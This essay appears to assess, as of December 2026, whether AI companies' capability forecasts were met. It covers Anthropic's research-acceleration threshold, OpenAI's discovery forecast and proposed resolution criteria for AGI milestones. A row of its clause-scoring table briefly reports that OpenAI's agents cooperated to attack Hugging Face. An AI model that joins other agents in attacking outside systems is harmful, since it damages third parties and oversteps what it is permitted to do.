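The words "observe or expect" favor Cotra. If Anthropic expects to reach double the earlier rate soon, it has already met the first part of the condition. Its filing used "may", which is weaker than "expects", but METR had found a figure of 1.97 in the company's own data for July. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The test for the cause also favors Cotra, since a contribution of 80% is more than "plausible" and "substantial" require.

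On the public evidence, Anthropic had probably met the threshold, as worded in the policy, by October 2026. The main doubt is about the baseline. Anthropic could resolve most of the dispute by publishing its baseline rate and naming the three generations of models behind it, which would reveal little about how it trains its models.

### Faster research without an independent researcher

Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimated the difference using Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth, so algorithmic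 progress has to be about three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people's work. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that with the same computing power for experiments,

$$\text{speed-up in algorithmic progress}=\sqrt{\text{speed-up in researchers' work}}$$

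To make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, AI would then have to speed up researchers' work fourfold to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold.

This figure depends heavily on the square root. If people's work matters more than experiments, and the exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, researchers need to work only about five times as fast to speed up algorithms threefold. Cotra found some support for the higher figure in informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and staff who have just seen an agent write a week's code in an hour may overestimate their speed-up because they forget how much of their work isn't coding.

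In spring 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, for this to be true, AI would have to be as useful to the company as having all its technical staff do everything four times faster, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely at the time. Cotra's estimate for October implies a gain more than twice as large.

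Even a tenfold gain would not make AI an independent researcher. Cotra compares such a gain to people living through ten days of work for every day that passes outside, so people would still be doing the research. A researcher who can now try ideas that used to take too long to implement still has to think of some of them and decide which results to believe. Bot Mutiny reported that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers, however, described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

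Anthropic could therefore cross its acceleration threshold with AI that fits OpenAI's description of a research intern, as long as the AI is fast, cheap and good at carrying out experiments. It could also build an AI that does whole projects alone and still not cross the threshold, if the AI is too expensive to run more than a few copies. An acceleration of about two times is consistent with powerful AI being close, but also with people directing AI research for years to come. The substitution condition comes much closer to measuring independence, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's AI was well short of meeting it in October 2026.

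## Whether the remaining milestones can be judged met or missed

Anthropic's numerical acceleration threshold is hard to judge, whereas one of OpenAI's 2025 forecasts turned out to be easy to judge despite having no number.

### "Very small discoveries"

In its October 2025 livestream, OpenAI called it "plausible" that models would begin to make small discoveries in 2026. The next month, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI was more confident but predicted a smaller achievement, saying it expected AI "to be capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026. It was also "pretty confident" that AI would make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond.

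OpenAI didn't define a discovery, name a field or limit how much people could help. Three results in mathematics settled the forecast anyway.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form five such pairs if they sit at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős proposed in 1946 that the number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than the number of points, and the model proved that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

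By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps built from polynomials. Each map has a determinant that measures how much it stretches space near each point. Under the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to undo. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

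On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An internal model had constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

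These results meet any reasonable standard for "very small." The evidence is public, and a proof is valid no matter who wrote it, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's own measurements, as they do for the research intern milestone. The proofs don't show how many attempts failed or how much people helped, but OpenAI's forecast didn't depend on either.

The forecast would have been much harder to judge if it had gone badly, because a loosely worded forecast can hardly ever clearly fail. If the best result of 2026 had been a slight improvement to an obscure formula, using a method suggested by a mathematician, OpenAI could have called it a very small discovery and critics could have called it a calculation. Even with no results at all, OpenAI could have argued that AI was "capable" of a discovery that nobody had asked it to make.

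OpenAI was too cautious, if anything. AI made significant discoveries in 2026, about two years before the date OpenAI had given for them.

### Greenblatt's test for powerful AI

Mathematics is only one of the fields in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, and most of the others have nothing like a proof. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable by listing three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to automate:

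1. AI R&D. AI could improve AI without human help at least about as fast as people would have done it. People might still settle a rare question about priorities.
2. Other scientific research. In most relevant fields, AI could do virtually all of the remote work at any one company or laboratory, once it had enough background information.
3. White-collar work. AI could do the vast majority of jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in America.

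Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three by the start of July 2027.

This rule works well for a complete miss but doesn't settle mixed results. If AI can do all of Anthropic's AI R&D in July 2027 but can't do a drug company's research, the forecast is neither clearly false nor clearly true.

Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required progress far above existing trends. METR's time horizons were on course to reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he expected AI to do worse on real tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. He thought that only a major breakthrough in algorithms could make up the difference, and that breakthroughs of that size happen about once every ten years. He also thought powerful AI might take another one to four years even after AI had automated all engineering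 at an AI company.

### What should have happened in 2026

Anthropic had not published predictions for the period before powerful AI, apart from Amodei's about code, so Greenblatt worked some out. He started from AI 2027, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025, 27 months before that arrival. Anthropic's forecast left 17 months, until March 2027, so each remaining step had to take about 60% as long as in the scenario (17/27 ≈ 0.63).

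| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Completes most two-week tasks, and usually succeeds at writing efficient code to run a large model on a different type of chip |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Completes most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
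| December 2026 | AI does the engineering | Fully or almost fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does the research too | Fully or almost fully automates AI R&D |
| March 2027 | n/a | Powerful AI |

These are Greenblatt's guesses at what Anthropic should have expected, so Anthropic isn't bound by them. His own forecast was three to four times slower. He expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where the table puts it in March 2026, speeding up engineers by about 1.75 times and usually completing tasks of nearly a day.

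By September and October 2026, AI had apparently exceeded the predicted speed-up and fallen far short of the predicted task length.

Cotra estimated that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and staff put the figure at about 12. Greenblatt's table for the aggressive timeline lists 5 for September, though his figure covers only research engineering and Cotra's covers all of the researchers' work. Both of the higher figures are uncertain, but even half of either would be about the speed-up the aggressive timeline required. Greenblatt had given only about a 15% chance to an engineering speed-up of more than ten times by the end of 2026.

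In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, but by then they should have been completing most tasks that take many months. Udinmwen reported that they also usually failed to write the code that runs finished models, although in the table AI usually succeeds at similar work by June.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found an even larger gap at higher reliability by comparing OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmark scores implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

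Several caveats apply to these comparisons. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, whereas Greenblatt's predictions are about randomly chosen tasks. Some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. Anthropic may also be well ahead of OpenAI, and it hasn't published equally detailed figures. But these caveats are unlikely to account for the gap between 12 minutes, or even a day, and several weeks.

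The two measures can differ because a little human help can greatly improve an agent's work. In spring 2026, Greenblatt had AI agents work on two software projects that would each take people between three and 30 years of work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. But they set poor priorities and tended to stop too early, so Greenblatt had to nudge them to continue. He thought 15 minutes of advice each day would help a great deal. An agent that needs this advice doesn't count toward OpenAI's 35%, yet it could make an engineer many times faster.

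Greenblatt's timeline also had some events in the wrong order. It put the ability to build huge, easily checked programs, such as a new version of the compiler for the programming language Rust, in October or November 2026, shortly before full automation of research engineering. AI could often do roughly this kind of work by March, when Claude had already written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. But no public evidence suggests that AI had fully automated research engineering by early December, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it had not.

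Greenblatt's explanation is that AI can recover from its mistakes when a program is easy to test. An agent can write tests, change its code, see what fails and try again thousands of times. Most AI research doesn't work this way, because an experiment can be expensive and someone has to judge whether the idea was any good. He thought AI had "quite bad" taste and judgment in many areas, and that these were improving much more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent.

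He still revised his forecasts substantially, raising his probability that AI will fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software to be about four times what METR's tasks showed, but it was more like 20 times. The revision was about AI R&D, so it didn't directly replace the 6% forecast for powerful AI by early 2027.

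METR's report on Anthropic later surprised other forecasters even more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times in November. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their dates are now among the earliest, but they are still quite uncertain whether such AI will arrive by then, half a year after Greenblatt's deadline.

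### The definition, clause by clause

The table below scores Amodei's definition on public evidence from early December 2026. "Not shown" means the evidence is insufficient, not that AI lacks the ability.

| Clause | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner: mathematics | Shown | AI settled conjectures that had stood for decades |
| The same: programming | Partly shown | Months of work on easily checked software, but frequent failures on the code that runs finished models |
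| The same: biology and physical engineering | Not shown | Specialized systems do very well at single tasks |
| The same: writing | Not shown | No blind comparison with the best novelists |
| Uses every interface better than the most capable people | Partly shown | AI can use the interfaces, but not always that well |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly shown | Week-long tasks when the results are easy to check |
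| Controls physical tools | Partly shown | Machines such as King's Adam ran laboratory experiments, but in a narrow field |
| 10–100 times human speed | Shown | AI already read and wrote this fast in 2024 |
| Millions of copies on the chips that trained it | Not testable from outside | Companies would have to publish the figures |
| Copies cooperate as people do | Shown | OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face |

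Amodei's example for mathematics was proving unsolved theorems, and AI has done this with problems that excellent mathematicians had failed to solve. His definition doesn't include deciding which questions are worth asking. Great mathematicians also do this, so a critic could fairly doubt that AI can do a mathematician's whole job.

The example for programming was writing difficult codebases from scratch, and Claude's C compiler arguably meets it. Programming is still rated only "partly shown" because the clause requires AI to be smarter than the very best people. Top programmers write working code that others can maintain, whereas Greenblatt found that his agents wrote low-quality code.

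Biology is a bad field for a forecast with a deadline a few months away, because testing a hypothesis about a disease may take years of experiments, while checking a mathematical proof takes hours or weeks. Isomorphic Labs' system is excellent at one specialized task, but a Nobel Prize-winning biologist also decides which protein matters and notices when an experiment has gone wrong. AI might already be able to do both without anyone having had time to confirm it.

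Writing is easier to test. A publisher could commission ten novels from prize-winning authors and ten from an AI, remove the names, and ask several hundred readers and critics to rank them. The readers would have to be people who didn't recognize the authors' styles. Greenblatt's observation about taste is a reason to expect AI to do worse at writing novels than at mathematics, since no program can check whether a chapter is dull.

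One AI has to have all of these properties. Amodei allows it to consist of "several interacting models", but the evidence in the table comes from different companies' systems and, for the laboratory work, from a machine built for a single purpose. An internal OpenAI model's success in mathematics and Claude's success with a compiler don't show that any one system can do both.

AI has not publicly met the "most relevant fields" part of the definition, because mathematics is the only field where the evidence is clear. Anthropic's forecast is still unresolved, since its deadline hasn't passed and a company could have a stronger model that it hasn't released. The forecast will probably turn out to be wrong, because AI would have to improve a lot in biology, writing and unsupervised work within a few months.

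### What the other forecasts still need

OpenAI's automated AI researcher, Legg's Minimal AGI and Hassabis's AGI have later dates, so there is still time to agree on how to judge them. This is how they do on the six requirements for a checkable forecast:

| Requirement | Automated AI researcher | Minimal AGI | Hassabis's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named ability | Larger research projects, with the field and independence unclear | The cognitive tasks people typically can do | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
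| Pass mark | None | None | None; the Einstein test covers only part of the definition |
| Deadline | March 2028 | Before 2028 | Roughly late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Probability | None | Over 50%, provisionally 65% | None |
| Visible evidence | Some internal statistics | None promised | None promised |
| Outside judge | None | None | None |

Legg is the only one who has given a probability. The draft criteria below leave the probabilities to the forecasters.

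The main gap in OpenAI's definition of the **automated AI researcher** is that it doesn't limit how much humans can help. This is why The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* could describe OpenAI as backing away from full automation.

Lifland and colleagues define a similar milestone in a way that avoids the problem. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This definition covers the whole job, including the parts nobody thought to list. However, no company would try the swap, so a judge would have to rely on the company's opinion of what it would prefer.

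Small differences in such definitions can also change the forecast. Redwood Research gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 AI companies would be better off firing everyone in AI R&D than going back to using AI from 2020. It gave about a 26% chance to the stricter condition that firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%.

A trial on real projects would be easier to judge:

> By 31 March 2028, OpenAI's AI completes at least 15 of 20 research projects in deep learning and alignment. An outside panel draws the 20 projects at random from those that OpenAI is about to start and expects to take a skilled researcher at least three months. For each project, a person may write up to two pages of instructions and spend up to eight hours correcting the AI, not counting time spent only on approving its actions. The panel mixes the results with those of ten projects done by people, and counts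 a project as complete if OpenAI could act on the result without repeating the work. The panel publishes the scores and the hours of help.

An AI that succeeds at half of such projects would have about a 2% chance of passing, while one that succeeds at 80% would pass about 80% of the time. Leaving out approvals lets OpenAI supervise the AI as closely as it likes for safety. The panel could keep the projects confidential, as METR did with much of what it saw at Anthropic, as long as OpenAI couldn't redact the scores. OpenAI could use the same trial for its softer forecast if it defined "a significant fraction". At 30%, the pass mark would be six projects.

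**Minimal AGI** needs a list of tasks. Google DeepMind's ten abilities are a good start, but requiring AI to match the median adult on all ten would be stricter than it sounds. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one adult in 1,000 would reach the median on every one ($0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$). In reality, people who are good at one tend to be good at others, so more would pass, but a typical person still wouldn't. Legg is interested in what people typically can do, so the test should consist of tasks that most people manage:

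> Before 1 January 2028, a single AI system completes at least 90% of 500 private tasks, including at least 80% of the 50 tasks for each of Google DeepMind's ten abilities. At least 80% of a representative sample of adults completed each task under the same conditions. At least 50 of the tasks depend on something the system learned at least a week earlier in the test. A government AI testing institute chooses the tasks and runs the test.

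The learning requirement exists because Legg named continual learning as one of AI's weaknesses. Without this requirement, an AI with encyclopedic knowledge could do well even if it forgot everyone it met.

**Hassabis's AGI** needs a test of originality that, unlike the Einstein test, works on a leading model. Such a test could look for a discovery that nobody has made yet:

> By 31 December 2029, a single AI system (a) scores at least as well as the best 1% of adults on each of Google DeepMind's ten abilities, and (b) proposes a new scientific theory whose central idea no person suggested. The theory predicts the result of a measurement that existing theory gets wrong. The developer publishes the prediction before anyone makes the measurement. Two independent laboratories confirm the prediction by the end of 2034, and a panel from several national science academies agrees that the theory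 is a major advance.

The extra five years matter because astronomers took four years to confirm Einstein's prediction about starlight. If the deadline had also applied to the confirmation, Einstein could have failed his own test because of the timing of an eclipse. The disadvantage is that people may have to wait until 2034 to learn whether Hassabis was right about 2029, although they would know sooner if AI failed part (a).

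Public forecasting questions already have resolution rules of this kind. In 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners, do well on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. This rule is much more precise than anything Legg or Hassabis has offered, but it measures something different. An AI with every human cognitive ability but poor control of robot hands would meet both men's definitions and fail on the model car, so forecasts on the Metaculus question aren't directly comparable with Legg's 65%.

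### Would the tests go out of date?

Some people will object that any fixed test becomes useless, because AI developers train their models for it or because AI improves too fast. Fast improvement made one forecast hard to check within two months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and probably between 15 and 40. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but the test had too few long tasks to measure such a capable model properly, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's whole range fell inside that interval, so METR couldn't have said with any confidence whether AI had already passed the range.

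Kinniment and colleagues mentioned the same difficulty in the full title of their November update, which describes AI R&D abilities as "getting harder to measure". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) even doubted, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that any finite time horizon would correspond to AI that an AI company valued more than all its human programmers. For this reason, the draft for OpenAI's researcher uses whole projects instead of a time horizon.

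The objection holds for fixed sets of questions, but a resolution criterion can instead specify how the judge chooses the questions. If a panel draws projects that OpenAI is about to start in 2028, they will be as hard as research is that year. A test used to judge a forecast also only needs to be accurate near the pass mark. If all good models score 99% on a test, it is useless for ranking them, but it can still show that they have passed 90%.

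People should do at least some of the marking. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of having a program score it. An agent might pass every automatic test with code that nobody would accept into a real project. But people may demand more from AI as they get used to it, which is why ten unlabelled human projects are mixed in. If the panel starts rejecting those too, its standards have risen.

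Companies would still train their AI to do well on trials like these. But new research projects, unlike a fixed list of questions, have no answers to memorize, so a company could prepare only by making its AI better at research.
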